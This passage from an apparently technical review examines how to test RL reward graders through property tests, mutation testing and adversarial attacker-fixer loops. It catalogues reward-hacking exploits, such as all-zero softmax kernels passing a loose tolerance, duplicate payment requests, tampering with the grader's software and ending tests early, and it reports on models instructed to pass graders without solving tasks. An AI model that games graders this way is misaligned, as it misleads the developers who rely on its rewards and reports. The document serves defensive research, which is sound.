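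Chen and colleagues mention only one trivial check for a returned path, the more direct property that no accepted route uses a missing edge. But a developer who had thought of that property would probably have put it in the grader. The relation about expensive edges follows from the meaning of "cheapest", so a tester can use it without suspecting a fault in how the grader looks up costs.

### An audit of four maths graders

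Gupta and Joshi take their figures on maths graders from an audit by Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*. Xin began with 4,990 reference answers, taking 2,990 from existing collections of maths problems and generating the other 2,000 to cover rarer forms such as sets and intervals.

The audit rewrites these answers using 43 transformations. Some preserve the meaning, such as adding a full stop, and others change it, such as adding one to a number. A third group changes the form in ways that may fall outside a grader's claimed scope, such as putting a box around the answer or adding a unit. For the first two groups, the transformation determines the correct verdict, so nobody has to label the results. The audit collected 307,420 verdicts from four configurations.

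This table covers the rewrites that preserve the meaning. LaTeX is a markup language for mathematical text, and math-verify is an open-source library.

| Grader | Rewrites tested | Accepted | Returned a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser derived from DeepSeek-Math | 28,570 | 95.2% | 100% |
| Cascade of exact, numeric and symbolic comparison | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| math-verify, LaTeX setting | 31,266 | 79.9% | 100% |
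| math-verify, plain-expression setting | 22,953 | 53.8% | 100% |

Xin describes the 41-point spread as a difference on identical inputs, but the graders were scored on different numbers of rewrites, because each score leaves out forms that the grader doesn't claim to support. Without the generated answers, the top two graders swap places, with the cascade at 88.3% and the normaliser at 87.8%. The two configurations of the math-verify library then accept 84.1% and 57.5%, so the large gap between them remains.

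Many of the rejections have trivial causes. Both math-verify settings accept `\frac{1}{2}` but reject it when a full stop or a new line follows. Changes to whitespace and punctuation account for 93.0% of the failures in the LaTeX setting and 74.1% in the plain-expression setting. These shares depend partly on the mix of tests, since half of the rewrites for the LaTeX setting were of this kind. The LaTeX setting rejected 37.2% of these rewrites and 37.5% of rewritten sets, but sets caused only 3.8% of its failures because the audit included so few. Stripping the final full stop is easy, but a developer whose tasks often have sets as answers would also need to fix how the grader handles sets.

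The cascade rejected no equivalent answers, but it returned no verdict on 12.7% of them, including every set and every unreduced fraction. Xin counts these separately from rejections because the two need different fixes, although the policy loses the reward either way if the harness scores both as 0.

The cascade was also the only one of the four graders to accept off-by-one answers, because its tolerance is relative. It accepted all 206 whose reference was 10,000 or more and rejected all 1,081 whose reference was smaller. Its overall false-positive rate of 16% therefore depends on the share of large numbers in the sample. The first integer generator that Claessen and Hughes print draws from −20 to 20, so tests using it would have missed this bug. Xin calls the cascade a reference implementation and doesn't tie it to a named library, so it is unclear how many training runs use similar code.

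The audit also shows why some rewrites should not count as tests of equivalence. Acceptance rates ranged from 0% to 75.1% for boxed answers and from 0% to 100% for scientific notation. Xin doesn't treat these differences as defects, because a grader that compares bare answers doesn't have to remove a box. But if the task tells the policy to box its answer, rejecting the box is a bug in the reward code as a whole.

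A developer can use these percentages to find specific faults and repair them before training. They aren't error rates for any particular policy, because Xin ran no training experiments and models don't produce all these rewrites equally often.

### Properties in pipelines, and properties written by models

Few published studies apply property tests directly to reward code. The clearest cases are the audit, the fuzzing study and the renamed train puzzles. Xin notes that the audit changes the answer to test the grader, whereas earlier metamorphic testing of language models changed the model's input to test the model.

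Related checks are used to prepare benchmarks. Yin and colleagues included repeatability among six checks on the graders they took from existing benchmarks. Of the 45 tasks they dropped for defects, 35 had code that counted skipped tests as passes. In five others, the answer key contradicted the rules on default arguments. They don't report which check found which defects, so it is unknown how many, if any, the repeatability check found.

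Zhang and colleagues' system, Veritas, gives properties to the model as instructions, in nine short rules for writing a grader. For example, the grader must fail an output that does nothing or only claims success, and it must pass a correct output even in an unexpected form. Zhang and colleagues argue that such rules have to replace tests because no attempts at the task exist yet when the model writes the grader. But a pipeline can produce an empty output to test the grader without any attempts, and Veritas does much the same when it checks the grader on the untouched initial state. If a grader fails that check, Veritas replaces it with a rewritten version only if that version passes.

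Veritas adds three things to OpenCode, an existing coding agent: these rules, a list of the evidence the grader will receive, and a library of rules for particular domains. With the same model, the additions improved agreement with the benchmarks' own verdicts from 0.56 to 0.79 on customer-service tasks and from 0.68 to 0.72 on software repair, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The comparison tests all three additions together, so it can't show how much the written rules contribute.

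Liu and Xie use property tests inside the reward to score functions that the policy writes, rather than to test the grader. Before training, they check that reference functions pass the tests and that faulty variants fail, and they call this check a limited quality filter. A wrong property in the reward is a grader bug, because the policy loses reward for correct code that violates it.

No published study appears to have had models write properties for graders and then measured how many bugs those properties find. The nearest evidence comes from Yin and colleagues, who found that models' tests of their own graders share the graders' mistaken assumptions. For a task about cancelling a booking, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a grader that required the raw text of the agent's tool calls to be valid JSON. The grader rejected all seven correct solutions, but the model's tests missed the mistake because they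 supplied only the parsed calls. A property requiring the same verdict after the raw text is reformatted would have caught it, but to write that property, the model would have had to realise that the raw text could vary.

A person can write general properties once and apply them to thousands of graders. Because the person writes them without seeing any particular grader, the properties are less likely to share one grader's assumptions. Each task still needs its own equivalent rewrites and incomplete outputs, and at that scale a model would probably have to write those.

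## Planting faults to measure what a grader or its tests miss

When a property test finds no counterexample, either the grader is sound or the test is too weak to expose its bugs. Mutation testing helps distinguish the two by planting known faults in the grader and counting how many the tests miss.

### Two hypotheses and a score

*An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing* (Jia and Harman, 2011) traces mutation testing to a 1971 student paper by Richard Lipton. The tester starts with a program that passes its tests and makes many copies, called mutants, each with one small change, such as an "and" turned into an "or". A test kills a mutant if it gives a different result on the mutant than on the original. A surviving mutant, one that no test kills, points to a fault that the tests would miss.

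Some changes have no effect on the program's behaviour, so no test can kill the mutant. The score leaves out these equivalent mutants:

mutation score = mutants killed / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

No tool can recognise every equivalent mutant, because whether two programs always behave alike is undecidable, so a person usually has to look at the surviving mutants.

Mutation testing plants only the smallest faults, though a program can be wrong in endless ways. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) defended this in *Hints on Test Data Selection* by arguing that tests that uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones too, which they called the coupling effect. Mutation testing also relies on the competent programmer hypothesis, the assumption that programmers write programs that are correct or nearly so.

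In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) turned the two assumptions into an argument by elimination. Suppose a program P gives the right answer on every test, and either P or one of its neighbours (programs close to it) is correct. A neighbour that differs from P on any test is wrong there, so it can't be the correct program. If the tests rule out every neighbour that behaves differently from P, then P is correct. The coupling effect makes this practical, because the tester rules out only the neighbours one change away and expects the same tests to rule out the rest.

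The coupling effect usually holds, but it has exceptions. Jia and Harman describe experiments on small programs in which tests that killed the single-change mutants also killed over 99% of mutants with two or three changes. But Budd and colleagues show two small decision tables that give the same results on eight test inputs and different results on another, even though those eight inputs kill every mutant of the first table. *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (2021) finds that rigorous studies consistently support the coupling effect, while the evidence for the competent programmer hypothesis is inconclusive.

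### Two places to plant a fault

A tester of reward code can plant faults in a solution to check that the grader rejects it. The tester can also plant faults in the grader to check the grader's own test suite, in which at least one verdict should change.

The route puzzle shows both uses. The reference solution is ABD, and deleting one node gives three faulty solutions: BD, AD and AB. The original route grader rejects BD and AB, so it kills two of the three mutants. It accepts AD, the direct jump that a policy could learn.

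Now suppose the developer repairs the grader by adding a check that every edge exists:

```python
def grade3(route):
    steps = [a + b for a, b in zip(route, route[1:])]
    if route[0] != "A":                          return 0   # start
    if route[-1] != "D":                         return 0   # end
    if any(s not in COST for s in steps):        return 0   # edges exist
    if sum(COST.get(s, 0) for s in steps) > 5:   return 0   # cost
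    return 1
```

Deleting each check in turn gives four mutants of the grader. The table shows each one's verdict on five test routes, with the verdicts that differ from the complete grader's in bold:

| Grader | ABD | ACD | AD | BD | AB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No start check | 1 | 0 | 0 | **1** | 0 |
| No end check | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| No edge check | 1 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 |
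| No cost check | 1 | **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A developer might test this grader on one right answer, ABD, and one wrong answer, ACD. Those two cases kill only one of the four mutants, the one without a cost check, for a score of 25%. If a later edit removed the edge check and brought back the original bug, both tests would still pass. Adding AD, BD and AB, the same three routes that came from deleting one node of the solution, kills all four mutants.

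The three routes work because each breaks exactly one rule. The route BC starts in the wrong place, ends in the wrong place and uses a missing edge. It kills none of the mutants, because whichever check is deleted, another still rejects it. The correct route, ABD, kills none of them either, because deleting a check can only make the grader more lenient. ABD is needed for mutants that make the grader stricter, such as one that rejects it by changing `> 5` to `>= 5`. Changing `>` to `!=` produces an equivalent mutant, because no legal route costs less than 5.

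Planting faults in a grader can't reveal a check that nobody wrote. The original route grader has only three checks, and deleting each one in turn produces three mutants. The tests ABD, ACD, BD and AB kill all three mutants, so the suite scores 100%, but the grader still accepts AD. Only the faulty solution exposes that bug, so a developer needs both faulty graders and faulty solutions.

Most research on checkers has planted faults in the checker's input. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) cites one such project, which ran 20,303 mutants against nine detectors of misused cryptography. The paper itself mutates the checker's statements that reject input, much as the example above does.

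*Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites* (2026) shows that the usual evidence for a test suite may be weak. The suite it examined had passed code believed correct and failed code believed broken. An outside reader who had not designed the tests then specified ten faults, and the suite caught five. No test triggered three of the missed faults. The other two corrupted internal state that no test checked, so catching them requires checking that state as well as adding a new input.

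### GPU kernels and the tolerance problem

The largest mutation study of a grader concerns KernelBench, a benchmark in which language models write GPU kernels, small programs that run an operation such as matrix multiplication on a graphics processor. Its checker also supplies rewards for reinforcement learning. It runs the submitted kernel and a reference on five random inputs and accepts the kernel if every output satisfies

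|output − reference| ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 × |reference|

In *Measuring the Checker*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) had a model write a correct kernel for each of 188 problems, then applied 124 rules for introducing faults. The rules produced 10,303 mutants. Of these, 1,594 did not compile, 279 duplicated another mutant and 177 were equivalent to the original, leaving 8,253 usable mutants.

A survivor among these might be an undetected fault or an equivalent mutant that the filters missed. Du and colleagues therefore counted a mutant only if they had found a valid input on which it fails, which they call a kill witness. They found one for 7,384 mutants and set the other 869 aside. The official check misses 1,248 of the 7,384, or 16.9%, but the rate varies widely with the kind of fault:

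| Kind of fault | Mutants with a witness | Missed by the official check |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, such as + changed to − | 3,349 | 8.7% |
| Indexing, such as swapped axes | 749 | 14.4% |
| Semantic, such as wrong tie-breaking | 858 | 14.9% |
| Boundary, such as a skipped last row | 1,735 | 22.9% |
| Synchronization, such as a removed barrier | 400 | 27.8% |
| Precision, such as sums kept in a shorter number format | 271 | 78.6% |

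The overall rate depends on this mix, so a different set of rules would have given a different rate. Arithmetic faults make up nearly half of the mutants because kernels contain many plus and times signs. A single rule, which stores results in a 16-bit format, accounts for much of the precision figure. The check misses 169 of that rule's 183 mutants. Going by the published counts, it misses about half of the other 88 precision faults, still a far larger share than for any other family.

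An error tolerance hides faults when the correct outputs are small. One problem applies softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that sum to 1, to 393,216 numbers. The average share is about 0.0000025, and the check allows an error of 0.01, about four thousand times as much, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes every trial. Returning zeros is also far easier for a policy than computing a softmax.

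The choice of inputs hides other faults. The official inputs lie between 0 and 1, so a kernel that omits a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, still gives the correct output for all of them. Drawing more random inputs from the same range would not expose the omission.

Harsher inputs can expose missed faults, but inputs that are too harsh make the check reject correct kernels. Computers round after each addition, so two correct kernels that add the same numbers in a different order get slightly different sums. The check's tolerance grows with the sum. When large positive and negative numbers mostly cancel, the sum and the tolerance are small, but the rounding error is still large. In a sum of 4,096 terms, scaling mixed-sign inputs by 300 made a correct kernel fail. Inputs that all have the same sign can be much larger, because the tolerance grows with them.

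Du and colleagues rebuilt a published fuzzing method from its description and found that it rejected correct kernels 107 times, so they discard any input on which the known-correct kernel fails. Two problems that use whole neural networks can't be graded at the usual 32-bit precision, because the official reference falls outside the tolerance when compared with a more precise run of the same code.

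A record of which input kills which mutant can also be used to choose effective inputs. A greedy algorithm picks the input that kills the most mutants, then the one that kills the most of the remaining mutants, and so on. Du and colleagues also chose inputs using half of each problem's mutants and scored those inputs on the other half, to check that the choice didn't merely fit the mutants it was based on.

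| Inputs per problem | All mutants | Held-out mutants |
|---|---|---|
| 5 official random inputs | 83.1% | 82.9% |
| 1 chosen | 87.1% | 84.5% |
| 2 chosen | 98.0% | 94.8% |
| 3 chosen | 99.5% | 96.4% |
| 5 chosen | 100.0% | 96.6% |

Two chosen inputs do far better than five random ones. The best pair is usually one ordinary random input and one aimed at a particular weakness. The random input is useful because 90 mutants fail only on ordinary random inputs. For example, if an input is mostly zeros, a kernel that reads the wrong position usually reads another zero, which hides the fault. However, the held-out mutants come from the same 124 rules, so the 94.8% figure is weak evidence about faults that the rules don't produce.

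The same record can show how much each part of an earlier repair contributed. *KernelBench-Verified*, a hardened version of the benchmark, added four sets of hidden inputs and a tighter tolerance. It detects 8.5 percentage points more of the faults, 4.0 from the inputs and 4.5 from the tolerance. All four sets rescale the original numbers without changing the array sizes, so adding more sets of this kind would not detect boundary faults that appear only at other sizes.

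Du and colleagues also asked a model to write inputs for 1,154 mutants that survive the official check. When the model was warned only that tests may miss subtle bugs, its inputs killed 42.9% of the mutants. This rose to 61.0% when it was given a description of the fault families and the safe range of magnitudes, and to 57.3% when it was shown the faulty lines. The model had more attempts per problem with the description, so the small lead over the faulty lines may mean nothing. The gain over the bare warning is large enough to suggest that developers should tell a test-writing model what kinds of fault to expect.

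### Edited runs in AppWorld and WorkArena

For agents that operate software, planting a fault means mutating a run, the sequence of actions that completes a task. Abrich did this for two benchmarks, AppWorld and WorkArena, whose graders also supply training rewards. AppWorld's row counters exposed the repeated payment requests. In WorkArena, agents use a browser to fill in forms and order items in ServiceNow, a system for managing workplace requests.

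Abrich wrote two kinds of edit. Some omit work or change a requested value, which breaks the task's postcondition (the requirement that the requested change was made). Others add something nobody asked for, which breaks the frame condition. Each edited run uses the benchmark's normal actions, and a separate check reads the resulting state before the grader returns its result. A run that the grader accepts counts as a false positive only if that check confirms the wrong effect.

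| Planted fault | AppWorld runs | Confirmed false positives | WorkArena runs | Confirmed false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing work or wrong value | 168 | 0 | 93 | 0 |
| Unrequested change | 48 | 6 | 36 | 36 |

The graders rejected 252 of the 261 runs with missing work or wrong values. The nine they accepted were equivalent mutants. Each left out a form field whose default was already the requested value, so the saved record was correct. The graders also rejected all 118 runs that correctly did a slightly different task, such as paying a different amount.

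The six false positives in AppWorld come from two task templates with three variants each. One template covers the payment requests for the dinner. Its tests match each new request to an expected share by recipient but don't count the requests, so a second request to the same person matches the same share and passes. In the other template, the agent adds the same song to a queue twice.

WorkArena checks for unrequested changes with a script in the page that sets a flag when the agent changes a field outside the task. The grader gives no reward if the flag is set, but submitting the form loads a new page, which usually clears the flag. When the grader ran once after submission, it accepted all 36 runs that had filled in an extra field. Abrich had scheduled 84 such comparisons, but the other 48 failed for technical reasons and are not evidence for or against the grader.

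The framework that runs WorkArena can also call the grader after every step. Abrich tested this with 12 extra fields. The grader caught every extra field that the agent filled in first, and every drop-down menu it filled in last. It gave full reward to all eight runs that ended with an extra text or reference field. According to Abrich, a browser reports a change to a text field only when the user moves to another element, so if the next click is on the submit button, the flag is set just before the page that holds it disappears.

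Both repairs are small. For AppWorld, Abrich added one assertion per template that counts the new records. The repaired tests rejected all six duplicates and accepted all six correct runs, along with 13 earlier agent runs that the original tests had passed. For WorkArena, a copy of the grader that keeps the flag outside the page rejected all 12 edited runs and accepted all 12 correct ones. The AppWorld repair fixes only the problem it was written for. One of the 13 agent runs had also started playing music without being asked, and the repaired tests still accept it.

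The contrast between the two kinds of fault is less clear than it looks in the table. Abrich wrote the edits after reading the graders' code, so the results partly depend on where Abrich looked. Variants of one template nearly always get the same verdict, so the 42 false positives amount to two missing counts and one lost flag. But the pattern also appears in a study Abrich cites, which altered the final states of correct runs in three sets of agent tasks, including AppWorld and ToolSandbox. The graders rejected 100 of 110 harmful changes, and all ten they missed were side effects in ToolSandbox.

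Three published training methods use a set of AppWorld tasks that includes the dinner template, and all three would give the duplicate the same reward as the correct run. Equal rewards don't push a policy towards duplicates, but they don't correct a policy that already produces them. In AppWorld's published baselines, 29 of the 249 runs that created a payment request made the same request twice, and six of those left both requests in the database. All 29 runs failed for one reason or another, so none earned an undeserved pass.

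### Frame conditions that the final state cannot show

One possible response to AppWorld's loophole is to compare the whole final state with the expected one, instead of writing an assertion for each template. Abrich notes that this is difficult because some fields, such as timestamps, legitimately vary, and some tasks have several valid end states. The comparison would also miss violations that leave no trace in the final state.

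*NFTBench* (2026) tests graders on agents that trade NFTs, digital tokens that record who owns an item. The study made 1,357 faulty runs from the reference solutions of 213 tasks and scored them with several graders. A grader that checks the goal and a few fixed rules on the final state detected only 6 of the 285 runs in which assets left the account without a request. It also missed every run that temporarily gave someone else permission to move a token. A grader that follows the whole sequence of actions detected all 1,357 faults. All the graders accepted 366 valid variants, so the stricter grader's higher detection rate did not come from rejecting valid runs.

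On 3,195 recorded runs by real agents, the final-state grader accepted 63 that the full grader rejected, and 43 of those contained a forbidden permission. Comparing all changes between the first and last states reduced the 63 to 23. If the full grader is right, the final-state grader wrongly accepts only about 2% of real runs, even though it misses almost 98% of the planted outflows. A mutation score measures how the grader treats a fault once it occurs. It doesn't measure how often agents commit that fault, which can rise quickly during training.

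Gaia2's grader also checks a sequence of actions. Froger and colleagues tested it on altered reference actions whose correct verdicts are known, so a developer can rerun them after every edit to the grader. But they point out that the altered runs may not resemble anything an agent would do.

They therefore also labelled 450 runs from real agents by hand. The grader's verdict matched the label on 98% of them, and 99% of the runs it accepted were correct. A model judge that received all the actions and criteria at once matched the label on 72%, and only 53% of the runs it accepted were correct. Labelled runs show how a grader treats the mistakes current agents make. But the labelled runs and the altered actions may not contain anything like the code-like messages that a policy learned to send during training.

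### Writing tests to kill mutants

A surviving mutant also tells a developer which test to write next. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, automated this step for privacy faults in apps such as WhatsApp and Messenger. Their system, ACH, uses one language model in three roles:

1. Given a description of an earlier privacy bug, the model plants a similar fault in a piece of code. The fault has to compile and pass every existing test.
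2. The model judges whether the faulty version really behaves differently, and ACH drops the mutant if it does not.
3. The model writes a test that passes on the original code and fails on the mutant. ACH runs the test on both before showing it to an engineer.

From 10,795 classes (units of code), ACH produced 9,095 mutants that compiled and survived the existing tests. The model classified 4,660 of them as non-equivalent, and these led to 571 new tests. In trials, engineers accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed but judged only 36% relevant to privacy. Of the 571 tests, 277 ran only lines that existing tests already ran. Each of these 277 catches a fault that earlier tests missed, but a tool that looked only for unexecuted lines would have discarded them.

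The model recognised only 47% of equivalent mutants, but simple preprocessing raised this to 96%. As *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) points out, a test that kills a mutant proves that the mutant isn't equivalent, so the equivalent mutants the model misses only waste effort and never lead ACH to deliver a test.

A developer could describe a concern about a grader to such a system in plain words, for example that an agent might repeat a payment. But ACH requires each new test to pass on the current code, so it protects behaviour that is already right. With the original route grader, it would reject any test that expects AD to fail, because the current grader accepts AD.

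Mutants can also supply a training signal for models that write tests. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, trained a policy that repairs software and writes a test for its own repair. A test of this kind easily shares the repair's mistake. To counter this, the training harness makes faulty variants of the repair, using fixed rules and a separate model, and adds other failed attempts at the same issue. It keeps those that the benchmark's own tests reject and pays the policy for the share that its test detects:

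verification reward = share detected + 0.5 if all detected − penalty for a wrong verdict on the policy's own repair

The penalty is 0.5 for accepting a wrong repair and 0.25 for rejecting a correct one. A correct repair adds 3 points, more than all the other terms combined, so the policy can't gain by writing good tests for bad repairs. A variant counts as detected only when an assertion fails. When the researchers also counted crashes, the share of issues solved on the first attempt fell from 43.0% to 39.6%.

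Mohsin and colleagues compared three rewards from the same starting model, on 270 issues kept out of training:

| Reward | Issues solved on first attempt | Accepted repairs that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct repair only | 39.6% | 28.5% |
| Plus verification reward | 40.7% | 38.4% |
| Plus extra credit for the assertions that detect faults | 43.0% | 41.7% |

The verification reward mostly improves the tests, and the extra credit also improves the repairs. But more than half of the repairs that the best tests accept are wrong, so those tests would be a poor grader for training another policy. The assertion credit also has no penalty for rejecting correct work. Adding one raised the share of correct alternative repairs that the tests accept from 78% to 84%.

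### Planted faults and the faults a policy finds

The main objection to these results is that a policy's wrong outputs may look nothing like mutants. A mutant is one small change away from a correct solution, in keeping with the competent programmer hypothesis, but reinforcement learning favours whatever scores well, however far it is from a solution. Changing one word in a correct message would never have produced the convoluted template code that Gaia2's judge accepted. The hypothesis may not fit the grader's author either, since about a third of GPT-6 Astra's graders in VerifierBench accepted no correct solution, which suggests they were more than one small mistake away from working.

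Mohsin and colleagues measured how well detection carries over from planted faults to others. They tested their trained policy on wrong programs from four sources:

| Source of the wrong programs | Rejected by the policy's tests |
|---|---|
| Fault rules used in training | 91.0% |
| Fault rules kept out of training | 84.0% |
| A model kept out of training | 79.0% |
| Real failed repairs by other systems | 74.0% |

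Scoring the tests on familiar mutants would therefore have suggested that 9% of wrong repairs get through, but 26% of real ones did. The mutants were still useful, because the tests rejected 62% of the real failures before this stage of training and 74% after it.

*GameEngineBench* (2026) found that mutants can also mislead a developer about which tests matter. In its tasks, agents write code for a networked game. The full test suites killed the vast majority of 567 mutants, and the end-to-end tests, which play through whole sessions, generally killed no more than simpler tests did. But of the 493 real submissions that passed all the simpler tests, 209 failed at least one end-to-end test, so a developer who had dropped the end-to-end tests to save time would have missed these failures. Mutants made by changing one place in a working program rarely reproduce the mistake of building parts that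 work separately but not together.

More mutants of the same kind don't solve the problem. If a suite kills M mutants drawn at random from some source and none survive, then with 95% confidence the share of that source's mutants that would survive is at most

1 − 0.05^(1/M)

This is 26% for ten mutants and 3% for a hundred. Mohsin and colleagues, who give the formula, apply it only to a fixed source of mutants and a fixed test, but a policy in training is a changing source.

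The objection applies to high scores, not to surviving faults. When a grader accepts an output that an independent check has shown to be wrong, the grader has a bug, however artificial the output. The all-zeros softmax and the duplicate payment request both exposed bugs of this kind. Du and colleagues make the same distinction. Their scores can show that a check misses particular faults, or that one check catches faults another misses, but not that a kernel that passes is correct.

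Developers can also plant faults that are closer to what a policy does. ACH starts from bugs already found, and Mohsin and colleagues mix the policy's own failed attempts with the mutants. For a grader, developers can similarly keep rollouts that turned out to be wrong, including exploits from earlier training runs, as permanent test cases. They can also ask a model to write code in a realistic style without showing it the list of fault families, as Du and colleagues did on a small scale with 60 fast kernels. Of the three kernels that were wrong, one didn't compile, and the other two had errors from families already on the list. Two errors are far too few to validate 124 rules, but a larger sample would show which families are missing.

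## Searching for false positives with adversarial agents, and repairing the grader

Planted faults test a grader on wrong outputs that a developer or a set of rules produced, but a policy in training will try others. To look for these, a developer can give a capable model the same task and tell it to earn the reward without doing the work. Each confirmed success is a false positive, so the developer repairs the grader and repeats the search. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) report in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* that a dedicated "hack agent" probed the training environments of the language model MiMo-V2.6 in this way.

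### The attack, repair and validation loop

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, use an attacker, a fixer and a solver, normally all language models. The solver first gets up to four attempts at the unmodified task, and tasks it can't complete drop out. Each iteration then has three steps:

1. The attacker tries to pass the grader without solving the task. It has three attempts, and the later ones start from summaries of the earlier failures.
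2. The fixer studies the successful attack and edits a copy of the grader to reject it. If the fixer decides that the attacker really solved the task, it leaves the grader alone.
3. The solver attempts the task honestly under the patched grader. If it passes, the patch stays. Otherwise the fixer gets a record of the failure and tries again.

The loop ends when all three attacks in an iteration fail, when the fixer accepts three successive "attacks" as real solutions, or after ten iterations.

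The solver is needed because a fixer can easily block attacks by rejecting honest solutions too. In the route puzzle, an attacker would soon submit AD, the direct jump. The fixer could respond by checking that every edge exists, or by accepting only the text "ABD". Both patches stop the attack and accept the reference solution. On a graph with two optimal routes, however, the second patch would reject one of them, and a solver that chose that route would expose the mistake.

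Zhong and colleagues make two additions to this loop. First, the attacker can read the grader's code for most of the run, which a policy in training usually can't do. This helps a weak attacker find bugs that a stronger one might find without the code. Second, the fixers share patches, so the same bug doesn't have to be rediscovered in each task that uses the same grading code.

### How many terminal tasks accept false solutions

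To measure the problem, Zhong and colleagues ran attacks on 1,968 command-line tasks from five collections, without repairing the graders. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 attacked without seeing the graders' code and passed 4,848 times. A model judge classified 75% of these passes as false positives, which occurred in 323 tasks, or 16% of the total. The judge found that the agents had solved the task in the remaining passes, despite their instructions to cheat, so a pass alone doesn't establish a bug in the grader. People checked the first 49 tasks with a confirmed false positive and found no errors by the judge.

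The share of vulnerable tasks depends on how duplicates are counted. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from October, attributes the same 3,632 false positives to 409 of 1,860 tasks, or 22%. The number from SETA, a collection of automatically generated tasks, is the same in both papers, so the whole increase is in the Terminal Bench family, where the two papers apparently remove overlapping tasks differently.

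### KernelBench and Terminal Bench

For the full loop, Zhong and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash as attacker and fixer, then had stronger models attack the finished graders. Some attacks came with a description of a publicly reported exploit, while others had no help. On KernelBench, the GPU benchmark, they tested the grader of one task, because all 100 tasks in the run share the same grading code. On Terminal Bench, they tested 77 tasks. The table gives the share of attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro that passed:

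| Kind of attempt | KernelBench, before | KernelBench, after | Terminal Bench, before | Terminal Bench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack with a known exploit | 62% | 0% | 50% | 39% |
| Unaided attack | 76% | 0% | 39% | 17% |
| Honest solution | 98% | 98% | 76% | 65% |

Shared code explains much of the difference between the benchmarks. The final KernelBench grader for the tested task combines patches from 13 other tasks and includes none from the tested task itself. Terminal Bench tasks have their own tests, so a patch for one seldom helps another. Some Terminal Bench tasks can't be graded properly from the state an agent leaves behind. For example, one task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but the grader's container looks the same after an ordinary deletion.

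The known exploits for Terminal Bench are also harder to block by editing tests. All eight tamper with software in the agent's container that the grader depends on. People devised them, and the loop's attacker often missed ideas of this kind. Unaided attacks by another Gemini model were probably more like those that had already come up in the loop, which would explain why their success rate fell further.

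Zhong and colleagues conclude that the loop preserves solver performance, but on Terminal Bench the share of honest attempts that passed fell by 11 points. In one task, which involved repairing a logistic regression, the fixer added tests that compare gradients with a reference. These tests block a faked result, but they also reject solutions that change the objective, such as by adding regularization. A single successful solver attempt shows only that some honest solution still passes, so the grader may still reject other valid ones.

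### What the reference solution did not exercise

Despite the 98% for honest KernelBench solutions after repair, the finished grader rejected every honest kernel that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in the test. To save time, Zhong and colleagues had validated the KernelBench patches by running the reference solution instead of a live solver. The reference solution doesn't use the standard interface for custom GPU code that the task instructions demonstrate, so it continued to pass when the fixer blocked that interface along with some exploits.

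One extra call to the fixer, with a rejected honest kernel as an example, relaxed two checks. Acceptance of honest solutions rose to 98% for Gemini and 92% for Opus, while attack success stayed at zero. After five iterations, an earlier version of the grader accepted 5% of the known exploits and none of the unaided attacks, but it also accepted no honest solutions. When its overly strict checks were relaxed in the same way, it accepted 41% and 61% of the attacks, so nearly all of its apparent security had come from checks that also rejected honest work.

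The fixer noticed the problem once, in iteration 11, when it wrote a test kernel that used the blocked interface, saw the kernel fail and narrowed the patch. The acceptance rate for Gemini's honest solutions rose to 94%, but the next exchange of patches between tasks brought the broad version back. A live solver that used the interface would have caught the error each time.

### Hardening with a weaker model

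Zeng and colleagues changed the loop to address both weaknesses. Before any attacks, their system runs the reference solution and records which files it changes, then uses that record to decide which files to copy into a separate container for grading. This prevents an agent from tampering directly with the grader's own software. Besides editing the tests, the fixer can later narrow the list of copied files.

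Each patch must also pass three checks. A model reviews whether it changes what the task requires, the patched grader must accept a stored collection of honest solutions, and a solver that has seen neither the grader nor the reference must complete the task. GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model, ran the loop for up to 15 iterations. The table shows how Claude Opus 5, a stronger one, then did on 102 Terminal Bench tasks, as a share of attempts:

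| State of the graders | Honest solutions accepted | Unaided attacks | Attacks with known exploits | Attacks with the grader's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separate container only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| One validated repair for up to 15 collected attacks | 93.8% | 24.5% | 15.4% | 83.3% |
| Full loop | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |
| Full loop without the three checks | 71.2% | 7.5% | 4.9% | 57.5% |

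Moving the grader provides most of the protection against known exploits. When the loop ran without this step, 82.0% of the known exploits still worked at the end. This supports the view that the shared container limited the June results on Terminal Bench more than the fixer's skill did.

Repeated rounds of attack and repair help most against an attacker that can read the grader. A single repair, even one informed by up to 15 successful attacks, can't address bugs that appear only after the first ones are fixed. In a task based on the Astropy library, the attacker bypassed one comparison function, then its replacement, and then found ways to fake answers or end the tests early, with each discovery leading to another repair.

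The evidence for using a fresh solver is weaker than the KernelBench failure might suggest. Leaving out only the fresh solver gave an honest acceptance rate of 91.5%, about the same as with it, while leaving out only the stored solutions lowered the rate to 87.6%. A varied collection of honest solutions can evidently serve much of the same purpose as a fresh solver, but it can still miss problems. In an image-classification task, a patched grader accepted all 11 stored solutions but failed to copy a file that a new solution needed. The fresh solver exposed the omission, and the fixer added the file.

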